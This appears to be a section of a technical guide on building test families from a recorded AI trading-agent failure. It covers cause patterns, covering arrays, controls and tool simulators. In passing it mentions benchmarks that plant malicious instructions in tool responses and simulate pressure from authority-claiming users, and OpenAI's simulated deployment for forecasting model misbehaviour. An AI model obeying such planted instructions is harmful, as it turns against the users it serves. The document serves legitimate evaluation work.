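### Several causes, and causes outside the model

The bad trade happened because the model wrote the wrong number and the order tool had no check to stop it. Repairing either fault prevents the loss, so intervening on either the model or the tool would seem to find the cause. Ma and colleagues also found that different edits could each repair the task in their failed runs. Each variant should therefore allow both faults. It should require the model to convert dollars into shares, and its simulated broker should not add a check that the real one lacks.

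Sometimes either fault is enough to cause the failure by itself. Suppose the model copies dollars into the share field and the price service also lists Acme at $1. Correcting the price changes nothing, because the model never uses it. Getting the model to divide changes nothing either, because $1,000 divided by $1 is still 1,000. A developer who tested one change at a time would reject both diagnoses. Testing all four combinations would show that both faults need fixing, but at 20 runs each this takes 80 runs, and three suspected causes would take 160.

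Other failures build up gradually. In 30 of the 47 runs that Shen and colleagues studied, the chance of success declined over many steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. A family built around one step would probably miss such a failure, so the cause pattern should describe the conditions throughout the decline, such as a long search through irrelevant files.

The cause may also lie entirely in the surrounding code. After DoVer's inconclusive tests, Ma and colleagues found that the browsing agent could not jump to the bottom of a page or process PDF files, which no instruction could have fixed. Once they added the missing functions, DoVer solved three of the earlier cases. Files left over from previous work can also make an agent fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when each task started from a correct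 copy of the program, but 36.5 percent when they inherited the state left by earlier tasks.

Developers can look for this kind of fault by comparing the model's raw output with the tool call the software sent. If the model wrote "five shares" and the tool received 1,000, the fault is in the code between them, and new tests of the model would not help. In the constructed trade, the number 1,000 already appears in the planning call's output, so that code did not introduce the error.

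The location of the fault also affects what the family of tests requires. Testing the order tool's missing check takes only a range of orders, but testing the confusion between dollars and shares needs a live model.

### The cause pattern for the trade

The diagnosis should end in a description short enough to check every variant against. The four-part form below comes from Bug2Scenario, a method for building test scenarios from known bugs.

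| Part | In the trading example |
|---|---|
| Entities | A customer who names a sum of money, the model that plans the order, a stock with a known price, and an order tool that takes a number of shares |
| Interaction | The model copies the sum into the field for shares without dividing by the price, and the tool accepts the order without comparing its value with the request |
| Symptom | The order is worth far more than the customer asked for, about 190 times as much at $190 a share |
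| Conditions to preserve | The request gives a sum of money and no number of shares; the tool accepts only shares; a correct price is available and well above $1; the account can cover the mistaken order; the simulated broker adds no check of its own |

Some of these conditions are easy to overlook. At a price of $1, the sum equals the number of shares, so the faulty agent would place a correct order. If the customer owned only 300 shares, the broker might refuse to sell 1,000, and the test could pass even though the model had made the mistake. The missing check belongs under interaction because the candidate version may add that check. If the developers required the check to be absent, they would have to remove the repair they wanted to test.

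## Generating variants that keep the cause

The cause pattern for the trade lists a few conditions that every variant must keep. Developers can change everything else, but a harmless change can look much like one that removes the cause.

| What changes | A variant that keeps the cause | A change that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I need $1,000, so please sell enough Acme" | "Sell 1,000 of Acme", which gives no unit |
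| The user's knowledge and temper | A beginner in a hurry who doesn't know the share price | A customer who works out the number of shares |
| Amounts and records | A request for $500 from an account with 10,000 shares | An account with only 300 shares, so the broker refuses the mistaken order |
| Tool responses and faults | A price lookup that times out once and then works | A price lookup that returns $1 |
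| Permissions | An agent that can see the customer's other accounts | A rule that a person must approve every order |
| Length of history | The request follows 20 messages about other stocks | An earlier message already gives the number of shares |
| Order of events | The customer asks for $2,000, then changes it to $1,000 | The price collapses between the lookup and the order |

"Sell 1,000 of Acme" is the easiest of these to get wrong, because 1,000 could mean dollars or shares. An agent that sells 1,000 shares may have understood the customer correctly, so a failed test wouldn't show that it confuses the two.

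Existing benchmarks and tools offer ready-made changes for most of these rows. *ReliabilityBench* sorts changes to the request by strength. The light level replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the user's constraints, and the medium level adds paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through the task. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a program that generates tests of model behavior, can add emotional pressure or incidental changes, such as a different user name. Its documentation also shows how to add a user who claims to be a manager and expects obedience. For tools, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) rewords the descriptions and makes the first call time out. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) adds changed data formats, rate limits and refused permissions. The faults in *ToolMisuseBench* follow a fixed plan, so two versions of an agent can face the same faults.

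### From a description to a runnable test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines three levels of scenario that help engineers move from a general description to individual tests of self-driving cars. A functional scenario is described in words, such as "a car follows a truck around a curve on a two-lane motorway". A logical scenario replaces the words with quantities and their ranges, such as the lane width, the radius of the curve and the position of each vehicle. It can also include conditions that link the quantities. For example, "follows" means that the truck's position must be ahead of the car's. A concrete scenario has one value for each quantity, and it becomes a test case once engineers add the expected behavior and the equipment needed to run it.

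| Level | In the trading example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A customer names a sum of money, and the order tool takes a number of shares |
| Logical | The sum is between $500 and $6,000 and the share price between $12 and $190; the sum buys at least two shares; the account holds enough shares to cover the mistaken order |
| Concrete | "Sell about $2,000 of Acme", at $40 a share, from an account with 10,000 shares; the correct order is 50 shares |

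The linking conditions prevent useless tests. For example, if a customer asked for $100 of a stock that trades at $190, the money would not buy one whole share, and developers could not say what the agent should do.

Menzel and colleagues work down from the functional level, but developers with a recorded failure start at the bottom, because the seed failure is already a concrete scenario. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes this bottom-up approach for cars. Engineers identify a concrete scenario in data from a real drive, then assign it to a logical scenario whose ranges contain its values or write a new logical scenario. For the trade, the cause pattern already supplies most of the functional level, so developers only need to choose the ranges and conditions.

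*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) tries to clarify the distinction in driving research between scenarios that fix every vehicle's path and those that fix only certain attributes. An agent's scenario usually fixes only attributes, such as the request, the account and the price. The agent chooses its own tool calls, and a simulated user may reply to what the agent writes, so two runs of the same concrete scenario can take different paths.

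### From 360 combinations to 20

Suppose the developers choose five wordings, four sums, three share prices, two currencies and three tool conditions. Each variant uses the same currency for the request, the account and the price, so none requires an exchange rate. The three tool conditions are normal operation, a price lookup that times out once before it works, and a lookup that returns Acme's price in a long list of other stocks. This gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 360 combinations. At 20 runs each, testing one version of the agent would take 7,200 runs.

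Instead of running every combination, testers often use a covering array, a smaller set of tests in which every pair of values appears together at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with four settings, two with three possible values and two with two. These settings have 36 combinations before any exclusions, but nine tests cover all the permitted pairs. Programs such as ACTS and PICT can generate these sets.

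The two largest dimensions determine the minimum size of the trading family. Each of the five wordings must appear with each of the four sums, and a scenario can contain only one of these 20 pairs, so the family needs at least 20 scenarios. The plan below shows that 20 are enough. Each cell gives the share price, the currency and the tool condition.

| Wording | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
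| "Sell about [sum] of Acme" | 12, euros, timeout | 190, dollars, normal | 40, euros, long list | 12, dollars, timeout |
| "I need [sum], so please sell enough Acme" | 190, dollars, long list | 40, euros, timeout | 12, dollars, normal | 190, euros, long list |
| "Turn [sum] of my Acme into cash" | 40, euros, normal | 12, dollars, long list | 190, euros, timeout | 40, dollars, normal |
| "Take [sum] out of my Acme holding" | 12, dollars, timeout | 190, euros, normal | 40, dollars, long list | 12, euros, timeout |
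| "Sell Acme for me, [sum in words] or so" | 190, euros, long list | 40, dollars, timeout | 12, euros, normal | 190, dollars, long list |

The original trade is in the top row, under 1,000. Together, the 20 scenarios contain all 113 possible pairs of values. If the agent copies the sum into the shares field, a cap of 100,000 on the order's value would still let the mistaken order through in 14 of the scenarios.

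The plan covers every pair but only 20 of the 60 combinations of wording, sum and share price, so it could miss a failure that needs one particular combination of all three. Testing pairs is still better than changing one thing at a time. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) tested agents on 15,456 cases with a single type of change and on a smaller set with combined changes. The agents' performance under combined changes could not be inferred from the weaker of their results under each change alone. The benchmark's tasks have only one step, so agents may behave differently in longer runs.

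The guarantee also depends on how developers divide the dimensions, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. If they treated share price and currency as one dimension with six values, each of the five wordings would have to appear with all six. The minimum would rise to 30 scenarios, but they would cover every combination of wording, price and currency.

A scenario can also include a pair without testing it. The old trading agent never looks up the price, so a timeout in the price lookup doesn't affect it. *SSCBench* (2026) studies a related problem in tests that give an agent a false claim. The tools the agent calls next determine whether it sees evidence against the claim. Developers should therefore record whether each run reached the altered response, and separately report the runs that did not.

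Each variant needs its own correct answer, since $2,000 buys 50 shares at $40 each, while €6,000 buys 500 at €12. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle information from several users, calculates such answers automatically. Its program lists all combinations of the relevant attributes, removes those the author marked as invalid, and applies the task's policy to the rest. For the trade, the policy is to divide the sum by the price and round to whole shares.

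### Requests in which the cause is absent

A family in which every request gives a sum of money could reward an agent that divides every number by the share price. The developers therefore need controls, which are similar requests without the cause. The simplest control is "sell 5 shares of Acme". The agent should sell five shares, but one that has learned to divide would try to sell a small fraction of a share.

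Developers learn most from a control that differs from a variant in only one respect. "Sell 1,000 shares of Acme" changes the unit in the original request, while the number, account and price can stay the same. If an agent sells five shares when given the original request and 1,000 when given the control, it has probably read the unit correctly. Another control could keep the request for $1,000 but provide an order tool that accepts dollar amounts, so that copying the number is correct.

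Controls can also reveal faults in the test itself. If the agent cannot sell five shares when every tool works, the simulated broker may be broken, or the agent may have a more basic problem. *M³-Test* counts a failure only if the model answers the original request correctly, because otherwise the tester could not attribute the failure to the change. The same rule makes sense for tool faults, because if an agent already fails with normal tools, another failure during a timeout reveals little about how it handles timeouts.

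### Changing what the tools return

Many variants can keep the user's request and change only what the tools return. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method to build a benchmark of 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. They started from the agents' instructions and tools rather than production failures, but developers can change the tool results in a recorded failure in the same way.

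A language model first generated a standard version of each scenario in five stages. It listed goals users might have, then wrote requests for each goal, some complete and some with details missing. Next, it wrote the tools' responses and specified which arguments should produce each one. Identifiers in the arguments had to match exactly, while free text could match in meaning. The model then wrote the correct sequence of tool calls, and finally the criteria for a good answer.

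To create harder versions, Naik and colleagues altered the tool responses in five ways:

- They expanded a response to 500–1,500 words with irrelevant details.
- They replaced a successful response with an error.
- They returned three to five plausible matches where the agent expected one.
- They inserted malicious instructions into the text.
- They left out part of the data without reporting an error.

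After each change, they regenerated the correct tool calls and the answer criteria. In one pair of scenarios, a customer asks for all orders from the past 30 days. The standard tool returns five orders, while the altered one returns three, leaves two values blank and still gives the total as five. The request and the correct tool calls stay the same, but the agent should now report three orders and mention the missing information.

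The validation combined software checks, a language model and people. Three production agents attempted each scenario, and at least two annotators independently reviewed the scenario and the agents' traces. A scenario stayed in the benchmark only if they all approved it. In one rejected scenario, the customer asked about refunds on all returned orders, but no tool could list returned orders, so the generator had written four order numbers into the supposedly correct solution. Naik and colleagues used such rejections to improve the generator's instructions, and repeated the process three times. They also removed scenarios with several equally good solutions, which makes scoring easier but excludes a common kind of real task.

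The final benchmark has 398 standard and 182 altered scenarios. The best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 74.8 percent correctly on its best framework. Its score fell from 82.3 percent in scenarios with one round of tool calls to 51.2 percent in those with seven, which supports including longer tasks in a family. Newer models may do better. The overall scores combine standard and altered scenarios, so they don't show how much the altered responses hurt performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, helped check them and judged the results, so its blind spots could affect all three stages. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent frameworks tested.

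Only some of these alterations suit the trade. A long list of prices keeps the cause, and so does an error that disappears when the agent retries. A lookup that returns no price breaks the condition that a correct price is available, so the agent should stop instead of dividing. Malicious instructions would test a different weakness. An error in the order tool is also risky, because an agent that retries might sell the shares twice and produce a large loss for a different reason.

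*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) keeps at least one valid path to the correct answer in every altered scenario in its benchmark. This rule is helpful because, without such a path, developers would blame the agent for failing an impossible task.

Developers can also change a recorded run partway through. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) used this method to create training data about model behavior. A program repeated the earlier turns word for word, changed one message or tool response, and let the conversation continue. The method suits failures late in a long session, where a variant that started from the beginning might never reach the same situation. It also keeps the old agent's earlier decisions, which a new version might not have made.

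### Letting a language model propose variants

A language model can write hundreds of variants quickly, but asking it for "more like this" may produce a narrow set. *Generalizing Test Cases for Comprehensive Test Scenario Coverage* (2026) gives an example from ordinary software. The researchers gave an existing test generator a test that drew a linear color gradient and asked for more. It produced a test with a plain color but missed the important case of a radial gradient. Their alternative turns the original test into a template that marks the parts that can vary, then fills in those parts and works out the expected result for each new test.

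The choice of model also affects the variants. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios from a description of a behavior and, optionally, example transcripts. With this tool, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral political questions, while Grok 4 wrote more with a partisan slant. A team that uses one model to write all its customers' requests may therefore get only the kinds of requests that model tends to write.

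*Bloom* can also produce close variants. In one setting, it generated ten basic scenarios and four variations of each, for a total of 50. But it tests whether a type of behavior appears, and does not check whether each scenario keeps the cause of a particular failure.

### How Bug2Scenario preserves a cause

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a method around that check in *Bug2Scenario*. They worked with Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA traffic simulator. Their starting failures came from DriveFuzz, a program that repeatedly alters simulated traffic to find mistakes. Of 1,000 runs, 169 produced at least one failure. The table shows their method and how developers could adapt it to the trade.

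| Step | In driving | In the trading example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Collect the route, traffic, weather and failure label, and the car's movements just before the failure | Collect the trace, account, share price and order log |
| Cause pattern | Record the entities, their interaction, the symptom and the conditions to preserve | Use the four-part pattern from the diagnosis |
| Proposals | A language model suggests changes to the traffic, route, puddles or weather | A language model suggests new wordings, sums and earlier messages |
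| Construction | Fixed rules turn each proposal into a scenario file and reject impossible ones | Code creates the account and calculates the correct order |
| Execution | The driving system runs in the simulator | The agent runs several times with a simulated broker |
| Graded review | People decide whether the cause survived completely, partly or not at all | Code compares the order with the request, and people check unclear cases |
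| Feedback | The model receives the results and revises its explanation or proposals | The same |

The language model proposes a change in general terms, such as placing another car closer to the junction. Fixed rules, not the model, set the final coordinates, and they reject missing or unsupported values instead of letting the model fill them in. In the trading example, the model could propose "a smaller sum and a cheaper stock", and ordinary code would choose the numbers and check that the account can cover the mistaken order. This catches proposals that read well but are impossible before any runs are wasted on them.

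Any cause in the model's explanation that the evidence doesn't support goes into a field for uncertainties and does not become a condition for the variants. The original failure remains the reference point, so repeated feedback can't gradually redefine the cause.

The review checks separately whether a variant reproduces the symptom and whether it keeps the cause. Two collisions have the same label even if one car was cut off and the other failed to brake. In the trading example, a test that checks only the order size would group errors caused by a stale price with errors caused by confused units. In the driving study, reviewers used the label "partial or boundary" when some of the original interaction remained but they could not confirm all of it.

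### What the matched test found

Cao and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that gave the language model only a summary of the original scenario and its failure label. Both methods used the same 30 failures, six language models, construction rules and simulator. Each model wrote one variant per failure with each method, which made 180 variants per method.

| Result | With the cause pattern | Without it |
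|---|---|---|
| Triggered some failure | 94 | 87 |
| Strictly kept the cause | 65 (36.1%) | 53 (29.4%) |
| Kept the cause strictly or in part | 99 (55.0%) | 80 (44.4%) |
| Did not keep the cause | 81 | 100 |

The difference in strictly preserved causes was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). If the pattern made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one experiment in ten. The gap was significant when partial and boundary cases were also counted (p = 0.011). Both p-values may be too low because the test treated the 180 pairs of variants as independent, although each of the 30 original failures supplied six of them. The pattern raised strict preservation by 16.7 percentage points with GPT-5.1, but made no difference with DeepSeek R1 and lowered it by 3.3 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

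The stronger lesson is that failing variants need review. With the cause pattern, 94 variants triggered some failure, but only 65 strictly kept the cause. If the researchers had accepted every failure, at least 29 variants would have entered the families without a confirmed match. The share of variants that strictly kept the cause fell from 62.5 percent when the original run had one failure label to 25 percent when it had two and 5.6 percent when it had three.

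Two Ph.D. students made these judgments by examining videos and traces. Cao and colleagues do not report how often the students agreed, or whether they knew which method had produced each variant. The methods differed by only 12 strictly preserved cases, so a few changed judgments could affect the comparison.

For nine of the 30 failures, none of the six models had produced a strictly preserved variant with the cause pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried these again for up to four more rounds, with the earlier results as feedback. It succeeded on two failures in the first round and one in the second. The last two rounds produced 72 more variants but no further successes. All nine failures had several labels, and some had conflicting evidence, which a longer history of attempts could not resolve. The study did not test the same number of extra attempts without feedback, so some of the three successes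 may have come from trying more often.

This study did not test language-model agents. Its division of work carries over easily, since a model can propose changes to a customer's request as well as to traffic, and code can build the account. Checking the cause may even be easier for the trade, because the number in the order either matches the sum in the request or doesn't. But it could be harder for an agent that gives bad advice after a long conversation, where checking a single number wouldn't show what went wrong. It is still unknown whether a cause pattern helps a model write better variants for agents.

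Agents also vary more from run to run, so developers need to repeat each variant before deciding whether it still causes the failure. When the agent fails, they can reuse the intervention from the diagnosis. For example, they can add "which is about 50 shares" to a request to sell $2,000 of stock at $40 a share. If the wrong orders largely disappear, the variant probably kept the original cause.

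### Keeping more than the failures

If an agent's behavior varies, keeping only the variants on which the old agent fails can make a useless repair look successful. Cao and colleagues use this rule, accepting a variant into a family only after it has reproduced the failure. The rule is appealing because these failures seem to prove that the test works.

Suppose the developers write 100 variants, and the old agent fails each of them half the time. They run each variant once and keep the 50 or so that fail. If they then test the same agent again on those 50, it will fail about 25. The failure rate seems to have fallen from 100 percent to 50 percent, although the agent hasn't changed. The developers can avoid this error by running both the old agent and the repaired one again on the selected variants and comparing only those new results.

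They would still leave a selected set that contains only the old agent's weaknesses. A new model may handle "sell about $1,000 of Acme" correctly but fail on "take $1,000 out of my Acme holding", which the old model always got right. If the developers had discarded the second request because the old agent passed it, they would not discover that the new agent handles it worse.

A better rule is to choose variants that meet the conditions in the cause pattern, which developers can check before any run. Every such variant stays in the family, whether the old agent fails it always, sometimes or never. Developers can still report separately on the variants that the old agent failed, because a repair has to improve results on those.

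### Near misses and the edge of the failure

Variants on which the agent fails only sometimes, or only slightly, help developers find where the failure stops. Developers can create these variants by changing the original request in small steps. The counts below are hypothetical and continue the earlier example, in which the original request produced 16 wrong orders in 20 runs.

| Request | Wrong orders in 20 runs |
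|---|---|
| "Sell about $1,000 of Acme" | 16 |
| "Sell about $1,000 worth of Acme" | 11 |
| "Sell enough Acme to raise about $1,000" | 3 |
| "Sell about $1,000 of Acme, which is about five shares" | 0 |

These results would suggest that the agent does better when the request describes the sum as the result of the sale. Developers could then add more variants with wording between "worth of" and "enough to raise", where the failure becomes less frequent. If a new version of the agent made only one wrong order with the original request but eight with "turn $1,000 of my Acme into cash", it would still have the failure, but different wording would trigger it most often.

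Near misses need more runs than clear cases. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and scored how strongly the model showed the tested behavior. Scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave similar results each time, while those in the middle varied much more. They found the same pattern when they compared slightly altered versions of a scenario. A single run of a near miss is therefore weak evidence, and a family of mostly near misses would produce unstable scores.

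Agrawal and colleagues propose a similar search for drones. If a drone loses track of a missing person when a gust coincides with a weak satellite signal, their system would generate follow-up tests with stronger gusts, different paths or an earlier loss of signal. They have published the design but no results. They warn that the search can become expensive without clear rules for choosing the next test and deciding when to stop.

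Developers can test some edges without a model. The cap on the trading agent's orders is an exact value, so they can send chosen orders straight to the tool. At $190 a share, 526 shares are worth $99,940 and 527 are worth $100,130, which tests the $100,000 cap from both sides. But if someone changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", the tool will still accept the smaller order and block the larger one. Only an order worth exactly $100,000, such as 500 shares at $200, would reveal the change. This is one of the changes that Chawla and Koul could not detect from their recorded orders.

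## Simulating the tools and data

To run any of the 20 trading scenarios, developers need a tool simulator, a program or language model that replaces the real system when the agent looks up a price or places an order. The simulator's fidelity is how closely it matches production in the details that affect the result. For the trade, the cause pattern already includes those details, and the speed of the broker's reply probably doesn't matter.

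Developers have five main ways to answer the calls, and many test environments combine several of them.

| Method | What it reproduces | Main costs | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded responses | The exact answers from the original run | Storage and the removal of personal data | The new version makes a call that isn't in the record |
| Hand-written mock | The rules that a developer wrote into it | Programming and upkeep for every tool | The real tool behaves in a way the developer didn't know about |
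| Language model | A plausible answer to almost any call | A model call for every response | The model invents facts or loses track of earlier changes |
| Working copy in a container | The behavior of the actual software, including its bugs | Installation, storage and updates | The software needs an outside service or data that the copy lacks |
| Read-only access to live services | Real data as it stands today | Access controls and usage limits | The data has changed since the failure, and the agent's own actions have no effect on it |

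### When the new version takes a different path

Recorded responses fit only the calls that the old agent made, so a repaired agent that looks up Acme's price finds no answer in the record. It is worse if the simulator answers the repaired agent's order for five shares with the stored confirmation of a 1,000-share sale. The agent may then apologize for a loss that never happened or try to buy the shares back. Only an agent that repeats the old mistake gets responses that fit its actions, so such a test can penalize an improved agent.

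Looser matching solves part of the problem. The simulator in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) checks whether a call means the same as one in a stored solution. If it does, the agent gets a realistic response. If not, it gets an uninformative one that signals a failed step. An agent can word a search differently without getting stuck, but one that finds a different valid solution gets nothing useful back, and the test penalizes it. This is acceptable when a task has only one right solution, but developers testing a new model usually can't assume that.

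### Hand-written mocks

A mock is a small program that imitates a tool. For the trade, it could store Acme's price and the customer's holdings, subtract the shares in each order, and return a confirmation. It gives the same answers every time, and developers can set any price. Mocking three tools would take little work, but some agents have access to thousands.

Mocks usually break where the real tool differs from its documentation. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated personal applications, notes that a real server may report success in a response that also contains an error code. A developer working from the documentation might write a mock that returns a plain error, so the agent would never encounter the mixed response. To find such differences, *MCP-Persona* sends the inputs of recorded calls to the simulated tools and compares the responses with the real ones on both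 call success and text similarity. Any team that keeps production traces can run the same check.

Some mocks leave out the effect of an action. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes this in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated health records. When an agent tries to change a record, the benchmark checks the format of the request and reports success without changing the record. The benchmark's designers disclosed this in their paper, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. The score depends on the agent's request, so the shortcut does little harm if the task ends there, but an agent that reads the record again to check its work would find the old data.

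### Packaging a trace as a container

A container bundles a program with the files and libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on different machines. Docker is the most common software for this. According to *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent can read and edit code with only a file system and a terminal, but running a project's tests also requires everything the project depends on. Containers can provide these dependencies, but setting them up is unreliable because each project has its own installation steps, and storing and distributing many containers is expensive.

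Feyzkhanov describes how Snorkel packages a production trace as a containerized task. The files follow a format called Harbor, from the team behind the benchmark Terminal-Bench. The trade might look like this:

| Part | Can the agent see it? | In the trading example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Yes | The request to sell about $1,000 of Acme |
| Environment | It can use the tools inside | One container for the agent, another for the simulated broker, and a database with the account and the $190 price |
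| Reference solution | No | A script that looks up the price and sells five shares |
| Verifiers | No | A program that checks the order log and the remaining shares |

A separate configuration file describes the task. The database holds a snapshot of the relevant records rather than a full copy of production, and mocks replace services that would be too expensive to run. If a task takes hours, developers can split it into steps, each with its own instructions and verifiers, and stop the run as soon as one step fails. At the end, the verifiers examine the trace, any files the agent produced, and the final state of the environment.

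Feyzkhanov recommends testing the task before using it to judge an agent. The reference solution must pass, which shows that the task can be solved, and a run in which the agent does nothing must fail. In the trading example, the second check would catch a verifier that only made sure no order exceeded $2,000, since an agent that never placed an order would pass. Developers who start from a production failure can add a third check by sending the recorded order for 1,000 shares to the simulated broker and confirming that the verifiers reject it.

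Containers reproduce real software only if the developers have that software. A company can copy its own order tool but not the broker's system, which belongs to someone else, so the second container would hold a mock and have all of a mock's weaknesses. ZenML's *Transforming Agent Traces into Agent Simulations for Production Evaluation* (2026), a summary of Feyzkhanov's talk, adds that teams must update the environment whenever production changes. The talk includes no measurements of how closely Snorkel's environments match production.

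### Reading from live services

Read-only access to live services avoids much of this work. The agent can look up real prices and accounts, while the simulator blocks or imitates any call that would change something. But the correct answer then changes with the market. If Acme has risen to $250 since the failure, $1,000 buys four shares instead of five. Live services also charge for use, limit requests and sometimes go down.

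When developers combine live reads with simulated actions, the agent's changes don't appear in the data it reads back. For example, an agent that sells five shares in the simulation and then looks up the account will find every share still there. To prevent this, the simulator has to keep a list of the agent's changes and apply them to whatever the live service returns.

### Why a simulator must keep state

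State is the information that a system carries from one call to the next, such as a customer's holdings. A record that the agent reads twice should stay the same unless something has changed it, in which case the next reading should show the change. A language model that writes each response from scratch can break both rules. The following hypothetical responses are for a customer who owns 10,000 shares of Acme.

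| The agent's call | Correct response | Faulty simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Look up holdings | 10,000 shares | 10,000 shares |
| Look up holdings again | 10,000 shares | 9,800 shares |
| Sell five shares | Order filled | Order filled |
| Look up holdings | 9,995 shares | 10,000 shares |

Each response looks reasonable by itself, but after the last one, a careful agent may conclude that the sale failed and place the order again. The test would then report a double sale that the simulator caused. The same fault can hide a real mistake. If the agent had mistakenly sold 1,000 shares, it might notice and report the error when a correct simulator showed 9,000 remaining, but not when a faulty one still showed 10,000.

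Some changes between readings are legitimate. Share prices move, so a second price lookup may correctly return $191. Developers have to decide which values can change without the agent acting and record when those values change, so that two versions of the agent get the same prices.

The most reliable solution is to store the state in ordinary software and use a language model only for what the software can't do. Sun and colleagues take this approach with coding agents. They use a real file system when the agent reads, searches or edits files, and a language model only to predict what would happen if the agent ran its code. They point out that file operations take little computing power and that a model might invent files. In the trading example, a database would hold the prices and shares, and a language model could write the news articles that the agent finds when it searches for Acme.

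### How accurately language models imitate tools

A language model simulating a tool often gives the right response to a single call. *SynthTools* (2025) compared its simulator with 20 programmed tools that started from the same state, and the responses matched in 151 of 161 calls (94 percent). Most mismatches occurred because the simulator and the tool made their checks in a different order. For example, the tool might verify the user's login before the other details of a request, while the simulator did the reverse. A run with many calls is harder to get right. If each response had an independent 94 percent chance of being correct, all the responses in a ten-call run would be correct only about 54 percent of the time.

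The results are much worse when researchers check the state behind the response. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 tool calls from 167 programmed environments. For each call, the model received the current data and the tool's code, and had to predict both the reply and the new data. The models were right 99–100 percent of the time when the call should have left the data alone, but only 10–23 percent of the time when it should have changed something. Accuracy ranged from 36 to 72 percent on calls with a single change, but no model exceeded 4 percent on calls with five.

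These figures probably exaggerate the problem. A prediction counted as wrong if any value differed, and some values, such as the exact time of a change, can't be known without running the code. The models also answered without extended reasoning. The pattern still matters for the trade, because a sale changes at least the shares, the cash balance and the order log.

The reply may also give no sign that an update was incorrect. Liu and colleagues looked at failed updates that involved three or more changes. For four of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reply text was exactly right in 50–64 percent of these failures. In the trading example, the simulator would return "order filled" but store the wrong number of shares. The mistake might surface several calls later, when it would look like the agent's fault.

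Ratings of realism are weak evidence because a judge can assess whether a response is plausible but can't check its facts without the real tool. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) used a language model to rate an environment run entirely by a small model with 8 billion parameters. The simulated tools scored 3.77 out of 5 and the simulated users 4.64. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a stricter method that compares each simulated response with the real one. It grades the format, the facts, the consistency with earlier calls, and how closely the response follows the tool's usual behavior.

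### Building a simulator from traces

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, tried to fix the problem of lost state without access to the original software. Their system, Trace2Env, works only from recorded runs:

1. Before any test, a language model reads the traces and compiles a reference book. It contains the format of each action, examples of real responses, and rules that seem to hold across runs.
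2. When the agent acts, a second model looks up the relevant entries, the current state and the earlier calls.
3. This model proposes a response and a list of changes to the state.
4. Ordinary code checks the changes against the rules, and then saves or rejects them.

Suppose the agent deletes report.txt, and the terminal prints nothing. Trace2Env should record that the file is gone, so that an attempt to open it 20 calls later returns an error. A model that only rereads the conversation has to infer the deletion again each time. Trace2Env also keeps facts from different runs separate, so an old trace can serve as an example of a missing-file error but not as evidence that report.txt exists in the new run.

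In tests on a simulated terminal, adding concrete examples from the traces to the basic description of actions and state raised the score by about 2.5 points out of 100, while adding only general rules brought no clear improvement. Results were unstable with 5–15 traces, then rose steadily from 20 to 36, the largest number available. A company with many production traces therefore has useful material, but Long and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator is limited by what the traces show. For example, if no trace includes an attempt to sell a stock while trading is suspended, the simulated broker's response would be a guess.

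### OpenAI's test on internal coding work

The largest test of tool simulation on production traces comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 120,000 records of employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent, choosing only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. This was part of a larger effort to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, and coding agents were the hardest case. A session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and network services. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict.

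The original agent used GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues kept each conversation up to its final turn and had GPT-5.5 redo that turn, while GPT-5.4 answered its tool calls. They gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original trajectory.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including temporary errors. This helps less when the new model takes a very different path.
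- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands in a container that holds the right version of the code, including files that the employee hadn't yet saved to the project's history.
- **A database of past tool responses.** Examples from other conversations show what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only services.** The simulator can consult network services to find out what a call would probably have returned.

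The simulator combines all the main methods except hand-written mocks. The language model mainly selects which source to use and supplies whatever is missing.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared conversation and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated version in 11.6 percent of pairs without the aids and in 49.5 percent with all four aids. Each aid seemed to help by itself, and combining them helped more.

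The judge would score 50 percent by guessing at random, so on average it could no longer tell the real turns from the simulated ones. A score well above 50 would not be better, because it would mean that the judge mistook some feature of the simulated turns for a sign that they were real.

This result does not prove that an agent would behave the same way with the real tools. The test measures how a run looks to one judge, but a release decision depends on what the agent does. If a simulator gave Acme's price as $19 instead of $190, the response would look normal, but an agent that divided correctly would order 53 shares instead of five. An odd date format, on the other hand, might reveal the simulation to the judge without affecting the agent.

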